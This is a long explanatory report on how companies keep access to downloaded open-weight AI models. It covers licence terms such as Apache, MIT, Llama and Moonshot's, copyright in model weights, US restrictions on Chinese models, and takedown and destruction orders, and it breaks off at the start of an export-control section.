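# Legal and technical protections for continued access to open-weight AI models

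## Open-weight models and the points at which access can be cut off

An open-weight AI model is one whose weights the public can download and run. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they determine its output. Meta's Llama family is a well-known early example, and Just Security also lists Mistral, from France, and Falcon, from the United Arab Emirates. By 2026 Chinese developers had a large share of the field, including Alibaba (Qwen), Moonshot AI (Kimi), Zhipu (GLM) and DeepSeek. Businesses use open-weight models because they cost little and anyone can alter them. A copy on a company's own machines also keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt or stops offering the model.

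That last advantage has limits, because a government can forbid the use of a file even if it cannot retrieve it. A website can also stop serving the file, a copyright owner can sue over it, and a company with an intact copy may be unable to rent the machines needed to run it. Protections against these events range from licence terms and constitutional law to keeping a second copy on another disk.

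### What a user downloads

To run a language model, a program cuts the user's text into short pieces, called tokens, and replaces each with an integer. The model turns the integers into long lists of numbers, combines these with its weights in successive layers, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. The program picks one of these tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

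To run an open-weight model on its own machines, a user needs the weight files, a configuration file, a tokenizer and inference code. The weight files take up nearly all of the storage. A model with one trillion parameters (in practice, another word for weights) fills about a terabyte at one byte per weight, and two terabytes at two bytes. The configuration file is small and records the shape of the network, such as the number and width of its layers, so that software can put each weight in the right place. The tokenizer holds the table that matches pieces of text to integers. It has to be the one the developer used in training, because with any other the integers stand for the wrong pieces and the output is gibberish. The inference code carries out the arithmetic. Users often take it from a general-purpose library, so a download may not include it. A user who saves only the weight files,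 which are the expensive part of the model, may therefore be unable to run it.

Downloaded model files can be risky because some older formats can hide executable code. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) quotes the precautions taken by the food delivery company DoorDash, which checks model files against cryptographic hashes (short numbers that change if any part of the file changes) and allows only secure formats.

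Users of a hosted model do not receive its weights. They send text to someone else's server and get text back, and whoever runs the server can close their account, replace the model or retire it. An order to the operator can affect every customer at once. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's hosted models concerned this kind of access.

Many companies fall between the two arrangements. Airbnb told Reuters, in a story carried by the Hindustan Times, that it runs its Chinese models only through approved service providers in the United States. The weights are public, but Airbnb still depends on a provider to serve them. In Semafor's *Chinese open-weight models reignite AI safety debate*, the China technology expert Samm Sacks argued that the safety of data depends more on who owns and operates the server than on who made the model. The server matters just as much for continued access, although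 a company that loses one provider can take the same weights to another, which a customer of a closed model cannot do.

Developers of fully open-source AI release the training code as well as the weights, along with the training data or at least enough information about it for others to study and rebuild the model. People who have only the weights can run a model and fine-tune it (train it a little more on their own data), but they cannot rebuild it from scratch. Companies and politicians often ignore this distinction. Airbnb, for example, called the Chinese models it uses "open-source" in a statement to Reuters.

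### Five conditions for continued access

The example here is a US company that runs a foreign developer's one-trillion-parameter model inside a product it sells. The company downloaded the files from a hub, a website such as Hugging Face that stores many models for download. It rents its servers and has no contract with the developer beyond the public licence. Where the developer's country matters, the example uses China, because most of the recent American measures concern Chinese models. The model's size is realistic, since Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026).

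A company can keep using an open-weight model only if the rights holder permits it, no law prohibits it, a copy of the model is available, the company has the hardware and software to run it, and newer models are available to replace it as it ages.

The developer gives permission to use the model through the licence. It can attach harsher terms to the next version, or claim that a company using the model has broken the terms of the current one. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and a second House committee wrote in a report of 20 November 2026 that new licences already require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. A copyright claimant who is not a party to the licence can also challenge the permission, arguing that the model derives from the claimant's work and that the developer had no right to distribute it. The licence is no defence to that claim,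 because the developer cannot license rights that belong to someone else.

Many government bodies can impose a legal prohibition. In the US, Congress can pass a ban, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, the main US export agency, can require an export licence, and the Department of Homeland Security can exclude a product from federal systems. The Treasury can impose sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the administration could sanction Chinese AI companies found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. The developer's own government can also legislate, as can any country where the company has customers.

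Obtaining a new copy of an open-weight model depends mostly on the hub that hosts it and on whoever uploaded the files. Either can delete the files or require users to fill in a form before downloading them, and a court or agency can order them to do so. Deletion from the hub doesn't remove copies that people have already downloaded. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) starts from the point that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. The example company would barely notice a deletion until a disk failed or it needed to prove that its files were genuine.

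Cloud providers and chip suppliers control the computing power a company needs to run an open-weight model. A provider can end the company's contract or refuse to serve a particular model, and a chip maker can stop selling or supporting the hardware. The people who maintain inference software can also stop supporting older model designs. Governments restrict access through these suppliers. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 applies to some data centres abroad if Chinese companies, or companies based in certain other countries, use a lot of their advanced chips over the internet, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026).

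That rule does not affect the example company's own servers, but it may well affect the supply of newer models. VOA also cites a person familiar with Moonshot's operations, who said that the gap between major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if the company lost all access to overseas computing power. Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, was already late by 26 November, and a source told Reuters that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. These reports rely on unnamed sources, and a rule that took effect on 19 November can explain little of the existing delay to a model due that month. The rule could more plausibly cause the longer delay, though some operators that already provide such services have until 17 February 2027 to obtain permission to continue.

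Developers can also stop publishing weights, either by choice or because Beijing makes them. The House chairmen wrote that Beijing had reportedly considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* considered a turn towards control entirely possible, because capable models could threaten Chinese interests as well, but found that it had not happened yet. American substitutes include Meta's Muse Glimmer and Nvidia's Nemotron, but Uren judges that they are not as good as the Chinese models. If this fifth condition fails, the company's existing model keeps working but falls further behind those of its competitors.

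### Restrictions on releasing, hosting, downloading, possessing and using

News reports tend to call any of these measures a "ban". Their effects on someone who already has the files differ a great deal.

| What the law restricts | Whom it binds | Effect on a company that already holds a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing | The developer | None on the present copy, but no successor arrives |
| Hosting | Hubs, mirrors, cloud providers | The company's own copy still runs; a company that relies on a provider loses service |
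| Downloading | New users | None, until the company needs a fresh copy or another version |
| Possessing | Everyone who has the files | The company must delete them, backups included |
| Commercial use | Businesses | The company may keep the files but must take the model out of its product |

The ENFORCE Act, an earlier bill, belongs in the first row because, in Just Security's reading, it could effectively have stopped American developers from releasing open-weight models. It would not have affected copies of Llama that people had already downloaded.

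Restrictions on use make it unlawful to run a model, even if the holder keeps the file. The fact that nobody can recall a downloaded file therefore gives its holder no legal protection. These restrictions can also cover anything people have built from the model. The House chairmen complained that anyone can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it into other products without disclosing its origin. This makes a use ban hard to enforce, but that does little to help a company that obeys the law, because its customers and auditors will ask what it is running and it will have to answer truthfully.

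### The US position in early December 2026

At the start of December 2026, the United States had no general ban on open-weight models, including Chinese ones, but it did have bans on the products of one developer, DeepSeek, in government work. According to Lawfare, the first came from the annual defence bill of December 2025, which required the removal of the company's models from Pentagon systems within 30 days.

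The Legal 500's *DeepSeek Ban Creates New Compliance And Reporting Obligations For Contractors* (2026) describes a broader order that the Department of Homeland Security later issued for civilian agencies. The department issued it on 24 July 2026 under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, with immediate effect, but did not publish the notice until 20 October. Civilian agencies must stop buying DeepSeek products and remove them from their systems, along with third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Contractors whose contracts contain the relevant clause must look for such products in what they supplied to the government or used to perform the contract. They have three business days to report any they identify, and they may not use DeepSeek in that work again. The Department of War and the Director of National Intelligence issued parallel orders.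 According to Crowell & Moring's *FASCSA Orders Require Exclusion And Removal Of DeepSeek AI* (2026), these define the covered products differently from the civilian order, which is broader in its treatment of products built with DeepSeek, and neither gives reasons.

Under the US order to remove DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies, a contractor with DeepSeek's weights on its own disk can keep the file but can no longer use it for a civilian agency. The order does not ban private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek outside government work, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). It also does not apply to other Chinese developers. Reuters reported in September that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

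Wider measures had only been discussed. In July the New York Times reported that the White House preferred targeted bans on specific models to a blanket ban, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. By November the Treasury and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy had discussed a milder measure, three people told Reuters. It would make US companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. The aim was to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan was gaining support or would become a formal rule. Reuters' *SpaceX's Cursor weighs phasing out Chinese AI models over geopolitical risk* dates the story about the disclosure plan to the week of 20 November.

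A disclosure duty would remove none of the five conditions. The example company could keep its model, its product and its servers, but would have to tell its customers where the model came from. Some companies would probably switch anyway, which is the purpose of the plan.

In the same story, Reuters wrote that US officials had stopped short of restricting or punishing Chinese AI companies. That is true of the private market in models but too broad as a general statement, given the DeepSeek orders and Zhipu's presence on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign parties to which exports need a licence.

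### What the House report would prohibit, and what it found

The House committees' report of 20 November goes further than any other proposal. Its sponsors were Republicans Andrew Garbarino of New York, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar of Michigan, who chairs the Select Committee on China. The investigation began in April with letters to companies. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), it examined the models' origin, data and training, possible unauthorised distillation, and whether the United States offers a good enough alternative.

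The report makes twelve recommendations, and only a few of them are prohibitions. Mint's *Chinese AI models powered SpaceX-owned Cursor* and Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* between them set these out:

- Federal agencies could not use AI models developed in China in their information systems.
- Contractors could not use them in performing federal contracts.
- Operators of critical infrastructure would have to remove them from sensitive functions.
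- Recipients of federal cybersecurity grants could not spend the money on them.

The first two would extend the existing treatment of DeepSeek to every Chinese developer. None of the four, as these accounts describe them, would stop an ordinary private company from downloading a Chinese model, keeping it or selling a product built on it. The example company would be affected only if it worked for the government, took the grants or ran something like a power grid. If it had one federal contract among many private customers, it would need a different model for that contract and a way to show that it had kept the two models separate.

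Other recommendations would make such rules easier to apply. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists a standard for establishing models' origins and an "AI bill of materials", an inventory of the models and components inside a product. The committees also want a national programme to build American open-weight models.

Congress had enacted none of this by early December, and its sponsors were about to lose their chairmanships. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses in the November elections and take over in January. The new majority may still take up parts of the report, but the bipartisan effort that the roundup describes at the end of November concerned chips. Members of both parties were trying to add export limits to the annual defence bill.

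The committees' first finding on use was that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely and that much of this use is hard to track. The main figure comes from OpenRouter, a US service that passes requests on to many models. In August 2026, 60 per cent of the token requests it received from the United States went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that such data could "drastically understate" the use of these models, because a company that runs a model on its own machines does not appear in OpenRouter's records. But companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic do not appear there either, so the figure is a poor guide to the American market as a whole.

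The three company studies are firmer but narrow evidence. The committees called them "illustrative, not exhaustive", according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Airbnb runs customised Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles roughly 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. Airbnb told Reuters that its AI activity runs overwhelmingly on US models, which is compatible with the 80,000 figure because that figure doesn't measure Qwen's share of the total. DoorDash had authorised and deployed several families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and now belongs to SpaceX, built its own model, Composer 2, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. The committees did not establish that any of these uses had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive data.

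Anysphere told the committees that it would explore phasing out Chinese models because of "geopolitical risk". No general law required this, so the risk alone was apparently enough to prompt it. Airbnb and DoorDash had neither paid a Chinese developer nor kept a commercial agreement with one. A company in that position has no negotiated contract to rely on if the developer changes course, and its permission to use the model comes from the public licence released with the files.

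## What an open licence secures, and against whom

A public licence of the kind that Airbnb and DoorDash rely on only matters if the developer has a right to exclude people, which usually comes from copyright. Copyright forbids people to copy, change or distribute a protected work without the owner's consent, which the licence gives. The owner can attach conditions, for example that every copy must carry the copyright notice. A user who breaks a condition acts without permission, and the owner can sue for infringement and ask for damages and an injunction (a court order to stop). Even a company that never distributes a model may need permission, because running the model copies its weights from disk into memory.

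*The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2024) argues that copyright covers neither the weights nor the outputs of a typical model. On this view, most AI developers probably have no right to exclude others, so they cannot sue for infringement, whatever conditions they wrote.

### Whether copyright protects weights

In the United States, copyright protects only what a human has authored, and the Copyright Office refuses to register works that a machine produced on its own. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) reports that the Supreme Court left that position standing in March 2026 when it declined to hear *Thaler v. Perlmutter*. The case concerned a picture, and declining to hear a case does not decide it, but the rule may mean that developers hold no copyright in their models' weights. People write the training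 program and select the data, but no person chooses the value of any weight. The program sets the weights by repeatedly comparing the model's predictions with the training text, calculating how a small change in each weight would reduce the error, and adjusting the weights accordingly.

Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* gives two reasons why copyright might cover weights. Someone still has high-level control of the training, which might be enough for authorship, and copyright covers compiled software, which is also a mass of numbers that nobody can read. The comparison with compiled software helps developers less than it seems to, because a compiler translates code that a programmer wrote, and nobody wrote an earlier version of the weights.

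US law also excludes procedures, systems and methods of operation from copyright, however original they are. The Turing Way's *Licensing Machine Learning models* notes that the Copyright Office extends this exclusion to formulas and algorithms. Weights exist to turn inputs into outputs, so a court could find them purely functional even if it accepted that they had a human author. Wolters Kluwer considers this obstacle harder to overcome than authorship. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (August 2026) reported that there was still no settled precedent and that protection was unlikely, but it cites Henderson and Lemley for this, so it is not really independent support.

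British law makes it easier for developers to claim authorship. Under section 9(3) of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, the author of a computer-generated work is the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation. A developer would still have to show that a file of weights is an original literary work.

The European Union has a separate right for databases, which protects investment and needs no author. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) argues that weights could qualify because they are a collection of numbers that can each be retrieved independently. The developer would then own the collection even if it had authored nothing in it. But the EU's Court of Justice held in 2004, in a case about horse-racing fixtures, that only investment in obtaining, checking or presenting existing data counts, not investment in creating it. Training creates the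 weights, so its cost may not count. The right is also open only to makers based in the EU, so Mistral could try to claim it, but Moonshot and other developers with no European establishment could not.

Trade secrecy protects information that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. A developer that puts its weights on a public website gives up that protection for those weights, though it may keep it for the training data, the training methods and any unreleased version.

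### What follows if nobody owns them

The absence of copyright would mostly help someone who wants to keep using a model. The developer could not use copyright to stop an archive from copying the weights, and a company that received them from another user could ignore the licence conditions. A person who clicks "I accept" before a download may still have made a contract, which can bind them even if the developer owns nothing. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this would help the developer much, because some US courts refuse to enforce a contract term that forbids copying something copyright leaves free. A contract also binds only the people who made it, so if one user breaks the agreement and posts the files, it does not bind a stranger who downloads them.

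The same reasoning weakens private claims over distillation. An American developer may be able to show that a Chinese company trained on the outputs of its model in breach of its terms of service. Those terms bind the account holder. They do not follow the outputs into the new model, and so they give the developer little to use against the US company from the previous section, which only downloaded the result. (The Treasury's threatened sanctions would not depend on a contract.)

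A licence remains useful for the other files in the download. People write inference code, and copyright protects it. The Hugging Face page for MiniMax's M2, a Chinese language model, carries the tag "custom_code", which means the model uses code supplied with it. A company that runs such code needs permission even if the weights are free for anyone to copy. Licences also differ on patents. Apache 2.0 includes an express patent licence, while MIT does not mention patents.

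No court has settled any of this for weights, so a careful company has to assume that the licence counts.

### What the main licences provide

*Current Model Cards* found permissive licences on 61.4 per cent of the 500 top models it examined. Apache 2.0 covered 223 of those models and MIT covered 63. Both are ordinary software licences that allow any use. Meta and Google wrote their own terms for Llama and Gemma. The Open Responsible AI Licences (OpenRAIL) combine a free grant of rights with a list of forbidden uses.

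Chinese developers have also begun to add clauses to the MIT licence. AboutCode's *Modified MIT License* reproduces Moonshot's text, which begins with the standard MIT grant. Willison (2026) quotes the paragraph Moonshot added for Kimi K2 in July 2025.

| Licence | Duration and revocability | Termination | Limits on use | Passing the model on | Governing law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Perpetual and irrevocable | Only the patent licence ends, if the user brings a patent suit over the work | None | Include the licence, keep notices, mark changed files | None named |
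| MIT | Silent | No clause | None | Keep the notice | None named |
| Llama 4 Community License (2025) | Runs until terminated; not called irrevocable | Meta may terminate for any breach, and the user must then delete the model; the licence also ends if the user sues over intellectual property in Llama | Acceptable use policy; separate licence for companies with over 700 million monthly users at release; no licence to the multimodal models for companies based in the EU | Include the agreement, display "Built with Llama" | California |
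| Gemma terms of use (as for Gemma 3, 2025) | Not called irrevocable | Google may terminate for breach, and the user must then delete the model | Prohibited use policy | Pass on the terms and make the use limits binding | California |
| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M (2022) | Perpetual and irrevocable | Only the patent licence ends, as in Apache | A list of harmful uses | Pass on the use limits | None named |
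| Moonshot's modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Silent | No clause | Display "Kimi K2" in products with over 100 million monthly users or 20 million dollars in monthly revenue | Keep the notice | None named |

Of these licences, Apache 2.0 best protects continued access. The Llama and Gemma licences protect it least, because a breach can oblige the user to delete the model, and the use policies are broad enough for a developer to find a breach if it wants one. The Gemma and OpenRAIL terms also reserve a right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise" where a user breaks them. The developer has no technical means to do this to a file on a disconnected machine, but the right could matter for a hosted copy.

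If a licence names no governing law, any dispute over it also raises the question of which law applies. For example, a US court hearing a claim by Moonshot against an American user would first have to decide whether American or Chinese law governs the contract issues.

Licence terms also have consequences outside private law. The Open Source Definition forbids discrimination against fields of endeavour, so a licence that lists forbidden uses does not qualify as open source. The EU's AI legislation has its own test for a free and open-source licence. In the US, conditions on redistribution can affect whether export law treats a model as published.

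Kimi K2, K2.6 and K2.7 Code all used the modified MIT licence, but Moonshot released Kimi K3 under a more restrictive licence that no longer carries the MIT name. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which broadly means selling access to hosted models, needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates together take in more than 20 million dollars over any twelve months. That total includes revenue unrelated to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. According to Roo, a separate condition applies to companies that use K3 inside their own products.

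The K3 clause makes it harder for a customer to switch providers, because each large provider needs Moonshot's consent. Customers still had several providers to choose from on release day, when Willison counted seven offering K3 on OpenRouter. The example company would be better off running the weights itself on rented machines, as long as it did not sell access to the model as a service.

### Whether a developer can withdraw permission

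A bare licence is permission given for nothing in return, and is usually compared to a landowner letting people walk across a field. US courts generally allow the owner to withdraw such permission at any time. If the user gave something in exchange, the licence is part of a contract, and the owner can end it only as the contract allows. Public licences are hard to classify as either type because the user pays no money.

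*Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) is the main American authority. Robert Jacobsen managed a project that wrote software for controlling model railways and gave it away under the Artistic License, an early open-source licence. Matthew Katzer's company copied some of the files into a commercial product and left out the authors' names, the copyright notices and a description of its changes, all of which the licence required. The trial court treated these requirements as promises, which made breaking them at most a breach of contract, and refused an injunction. The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit held that they were conditions, because the licence gave permission "provided that" the user met them, and that copying without meeting them could be copyright infringement.

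The court also recognised that a developer who gives software away can get something of value in return, such as reputation and improvements from others. This supports the view that a user who complies with a public licence has given something in exchange for it, and so has more than a bare licence. The case does not settle that argument, because it was about enforcing conditions, not revocation.

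The word "irrevocable" in a licence removes most of the doubt about whether the developer can later withdraw it, but the developer can still enforce its conditions. The grant in Apache 2.0 is "subject to" the licence's terms, so a company that strips out the required notices cannot rely on the grant being irrevocable.

Neither the MIT licence nor Moonshot's version of it includes the word "irrevocable". If a developer tried to revoke either licence, a company using the model could invoke estoppel, a rule that stops people from going back on their conduct after others have reasonably relied on it. In a US copyright case, the company would typically have to show that the developer knew how the company was using the work and led it to believe it could continue, that the company did not know otherwise, and that it would now be harmed by having relied on the developer's conduct. A company that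 built a product on a model released under the MIT licence should have a strong case, because the developer gave everyone permission to use, copy and sell the software "without restriction" and published the model so that people would do so.

Estoppel has limits. It is a defence, so the company may have to go through a lawsuit to establish it, and the result depends on how that company has relied on the licence. Someone who first downloads the model after a public revocation did not rely on the licence while it was being offered, and would have little basis for the defence.

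A change of terms is more likely than an outright revocation. A commit (a recorded change) on the page for MiniMax's M2 replaced the licence label "mit" with "modified-mit" after the model was public. A user who took a copy under plain MIT can argue that the later text does not apply to that copy, but needs to be able to prove which text came with it. Companies should therefore save the licence file, version identifier and download date with the weights.

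Few disputes of this kind have reached court. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in late 2024, no developer had sought damages or an injunction for a breach of its model terms, and the only sanction they found was the suspension of some accounts. People were using modified versions of Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent. The model's licence forbade many of these abuses, but the San Francisco City Attorney, not a developer, sued the operators of sites that made such images.

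Recording Law's *AI Model Licensing* reports two incidents that could serve as test cases: in March 2026 the Japanese company Rakuten launched a model built on DeepSeek V3 after deleting the original MIT licence file, and Cursor shipped Composer 2 without crediting Kimi K2.5. If these accounts are right, the Rakuten case is simpler, because the MIT licence requires its notice in every copy. Cursor would have had to display the Kimi K2.5 name only if it had passed the thresholds in Moonshot's licence. Nobody in *Jacobsen* disputed that copyright covered the railway software, but the decision would help DeepSeek or Moonshot only if copyright also covered their model weights.

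### Three releases that their developers withdrew

Researchers at Microsoft released the language model WizardLM-2 in April 2024, with two versions under Apache 2.0. The team took the files down about a day later and explained that it had missed a required test for toxic output. Users who had already downloaded the weights put copies back on Hugging Face.

Stable Diffusion 1.5 was widely used. Runway, one of the companies behind it, published the model in October 2022 under the OpenRAIL-M licence, then deleted the model's Hugging Face page in August 2024 without a public explanation. Programs that fetched the model from that page stopped working until someone pointed them to another copy. Other copies were easy to find, and the licence allowed anyone to host one if they passed on its list of forbidden uses.

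Microsoft released VibeVoice, a speech generator, under the MIT licence in August 2025. In early September it withdrew the weights of the largest version and disabled the code repository, saying of the latter that people had used the tool in ways it had not intended. Community copies of the code and weights stayed online.

In all three cases the licence allowed other people to host the model, so the developer's withdrawal did not end public access. The cases are weaker evidence on whether a licence can be revoked, because Microsoft and Runway stopped distributing the files, which any developer is free to do, but as far as is publicly known neither claimed that existing licences had ended or sued anyone over a copy. The VibeVoice copies survived even though the MIT licence has no irrevocability clause, but perhaps only because Microsoft did not try to remove them.

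### Whom a licence does not bind

A licence is a promise by the rights holder not to use its own rights against people who comply with the terms. It cannot waive anyone else's rights or limit the powers of a state. The DeepSeek removal orders apply to federal contractors no matter how permissive DeepSeek's licence is. An export agency can restrict a model released under Apache 2.0, and a cloud provider can refuse to run it.

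A state can make a developer end a licence. The California AI Transparency Act requires large providers of generative AI to maintain their systems' ability to mark content as AI-generated, and to bind licensees by contract to preserve it. Henderson and Lemley explain that if a provider learns a licensee has removed this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. A provider that had released its model under Apache 2.0 would have promised never to revoke the licence, but the licensee could not safely rely on that promise, because the statute also requires the licensee to stop.

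Other developers can have rights in the model too. Many open-weight models are fine-tuned versions of earlier ones, and the person who did the fine-tuning can license only their own contribution. If someone fine-tunes Llama and labels the result "Apache 2.0", Meta's conditions still apply. *Current Model Cards* lists licence mismatch and licence conflict among the known problems of applying open-source licences to AI. A company should trace a model back to its original developer and read the licence for each version.

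### Claims by owners of the training data

The MIT licence provides software "as is" and expressly disclaims any warranty of noninfringement, so it does not guarantee that a model is free of claims by the photographers, songwriters and publishers whose work was used to train it. For someone who holds a copy of a model, the important question is whether the weights contain copies of these works, because anyone who copies the weights would then be copying the works too. An English court and a German court answered this question differently, a week apart, in November 2025.

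*Getty Images v Stability AI* concerned Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had trained on millions of images from the internet, including Getty's. Getty gave up its main claims at the end of the trial. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Stability's witnesses gave fairly convincing evidence that all the training took place on servers outside the United Kingdom, where UK copyright does not apply. Stability had also agreed to block the prompts that produced the disputed images.

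The main remaining copyright claim was for secondary infringement, which covers people who import or distribute an "article" that is an "infringing copy". The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that an article can be intangible, as Mondaq reports, so a downloadable file can qualify. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy, and Taylor Wessing (2025) quotes her finding that the weights "have never contained or stored an infringing copy". Getty had not tried to prove that they did. According to Sookman (2025), it argued that the weights counted as an infringing copy because Stability would have infringed copyright if it had made them in the UK.

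Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, which she said had "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt, 2025, *Getty vs Stability AI ruling is ‘damp squib’*). Getty took it to the Court of Appeal in 2026 (Pinsent Masons, *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*).

A win for Getty there would hurt open-weight models in particular. Taylor Wessing (2026) observes that Stability imports and distributes the weights in the UK only for the downloadable version, because the servers for the web version are abroad. The web version would presumably remain lawful, so British users could keep using the model through a foreign website even though importing the same weights had become unlawful. A developer could avoid the problem by not offering downloads in the UK.

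The Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion in *GEMA v OpenAI*. GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters and composers in Germany, sued over song lyrics that ChatGPT repeated in response to prompts. The court ruled on 11 November 2025 that the memorisation of the lyrics in the model was itself an act of reproduction (Meese 2025, *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*). EU law allows copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. According to The Decoder's account of the ruling, this exception covers the copies needed to assemble a training dataset but not works that end up inside the model. OpenAI appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court in early December 2025 (MME 2026).

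The same Munich court extended this reasoning on 31 July 2026 in *GEMA v Suno*, a case about a music generator and six songs. It ordered Suno to stop storing the songs as parameters in its model and to stop offering that model in Germany, as PPC Land reports. The judges compared the model with a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards information and still counts as a copy, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026). Reed Smith (2026) notes that the judgment is not final and that the OpenAI appeal was still pending in August.

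The Suno ruling and *Getty* may be closer than the Freelance suggests in writing that they directly contradict each other. The German cases had evidence of memorisation. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* notes that Suno's model reproduced the songs in response to relatively simple prompts. Getty presented no such evidence about the weights. An English judge might well find a copy inside a model that reproduced a protected song word for word, and a German judge might find none in a model that never did so. On this view, the risk depends on the model and the work. Open-weight models are easier to test for memorisation because anyone can download one, remove the filters and search it, whereas a hosted service can filter its prompts and outputs, as Stability did.

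Neither OpenAI nor Suno had released its model's weights, so the German rulings do not directly decide what happens to a hub or a downloader, but their reasoning could also apply to both. The court in *Suno* treated the songs in a model on German servers as a reproduction, and the offering of the model as a communication to the public. A mirror in Frankfurt also stores the model and offers it to others. A company that only runs a downloaded model has a better argument that it is not responsible, because the *OpenAI* court relied partly on OpenAI having chosen the training data and trained the model. But that argument may only help with the outputs, since the company itself makes the copy on its disk.

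*Like Company v Google*, brought by a Hungarian publisher over Google's Gemini chatbot, is the first generative AI case before the EU's Court of Justice. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. He called the questions about training hypothetical because there was no evidence that Gemini had trained on the publisher's articles. According to Hannes Snellman's *AI And Copyright* (2026), he nevertheless thought that the text and data mining exception generally covers training, as long as the developer had lawful access to the works and the owners had not reserved their rights. This is friendlier to developers than the Munich rulings, but it may not help with memorisation, since he was discussing the use of works in training and the Munich court objected to what remained in the model afterwards. His opinion does not bind the court, which will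 rule in the coming months, according to Landauro and Foo's *Setback for Google as EU court adviser warns AI chatbot may breach* (2026).

US courts have mostly dealt with these disputes under fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), a case about the open-weight Llama models, Meta won on the record before the court. Taylor Wessing points out that the judge did not analyse whether the weights were copies. The case would have been a poor one for arguing that they were, because the plaintiffs' expert could not get Llama to produce more than about 50 words from any of their books. New suits are still being filed, including one reported in Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*, in which Evox Productions accuses Stability, Runway and the website DeviantArt of using at least 100,000 of its car photographs to train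 image generators.

### Takedown notices and destruction orders

A copyright claimant can get a model removed from a hub without a judge examining the claim. Under 17 U.S.C. 512, a US host avoids damages for its users' infringements if it promptly removes material after receiving a proper notice. The uploader can send a counter-notice, and the host then restores the files after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant sues. A foreign uploader has to accept the jurisdiction of a US court in its counter-notice, which a Chinese developer may not want to do. A claimant can use this process even though it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights or whether the weights contain anyone's work.

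Developers have used this procedure too. In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, Meta sent GitHub a notice against a script that downloaded them. When Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022, Stability called the release a leak of its intellectual property and informally asked Hugging Face to remove the model. Hugging Face flagged the page as disputed and waited for a formal legal request, and Stability soon dropped the matter. If Stability had sent a formal notice, Hugging Face would probably have taken the model down for a time.

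A destruction order can reach files on a company's own disks, while a takedown notice only affects the host. Under 17 U.S.C. 503, a US court can impound disputed copies during a case and order their destruction in its final judgment. This covers copies made or used in violation of the owner's rights, and articles "by means of which such copies" can be reproduced. A claimant could argue that model weights fall into either category. The second would be useful if a model can generate a work but the court does not accept that the model stores it. The New York Times asked for the destruction of OpenAI's GPT models in its December 2023 complaint.

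Judges do not have to grant such a request and may find damages sufficient, especially if only a small part of a model's training data belonged to the claimant. Settlements can also leave models intact. Anthropic settled for 1.5 billion dollars after a judge found that it had stored over seven million pirated books, according to Mills. The settlement required it to destroy the pirated files, but not its models.

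A destruction order generally binds the parties to the case and anyone acting with them. If a claimant won an order against Moonshot, the example company would not automatically have to delete its copy of the model. The claimant could sue the company separately, though, and not knowing of any infringement would not protect the company from liability in the US. The disclosure duty under discussion in Washington would make users of Chinese models easier to find. Providers of hosted services often promise to cover such claims against their customers. Cooley's *Unlocking the Weights* (2026) warns that companies running open-weight models themselves may have no such indemnity, in which case the example company would pay for its own defence and any damages.

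## Whether publication takes weights out of export control

The US Commerce Department's export regulations exclude material that is already public. Without that exclusion, even a model under Apache 2.0 could be subject to export control. Whether a model qualifies depends on how its developer released it.

### How US export control works

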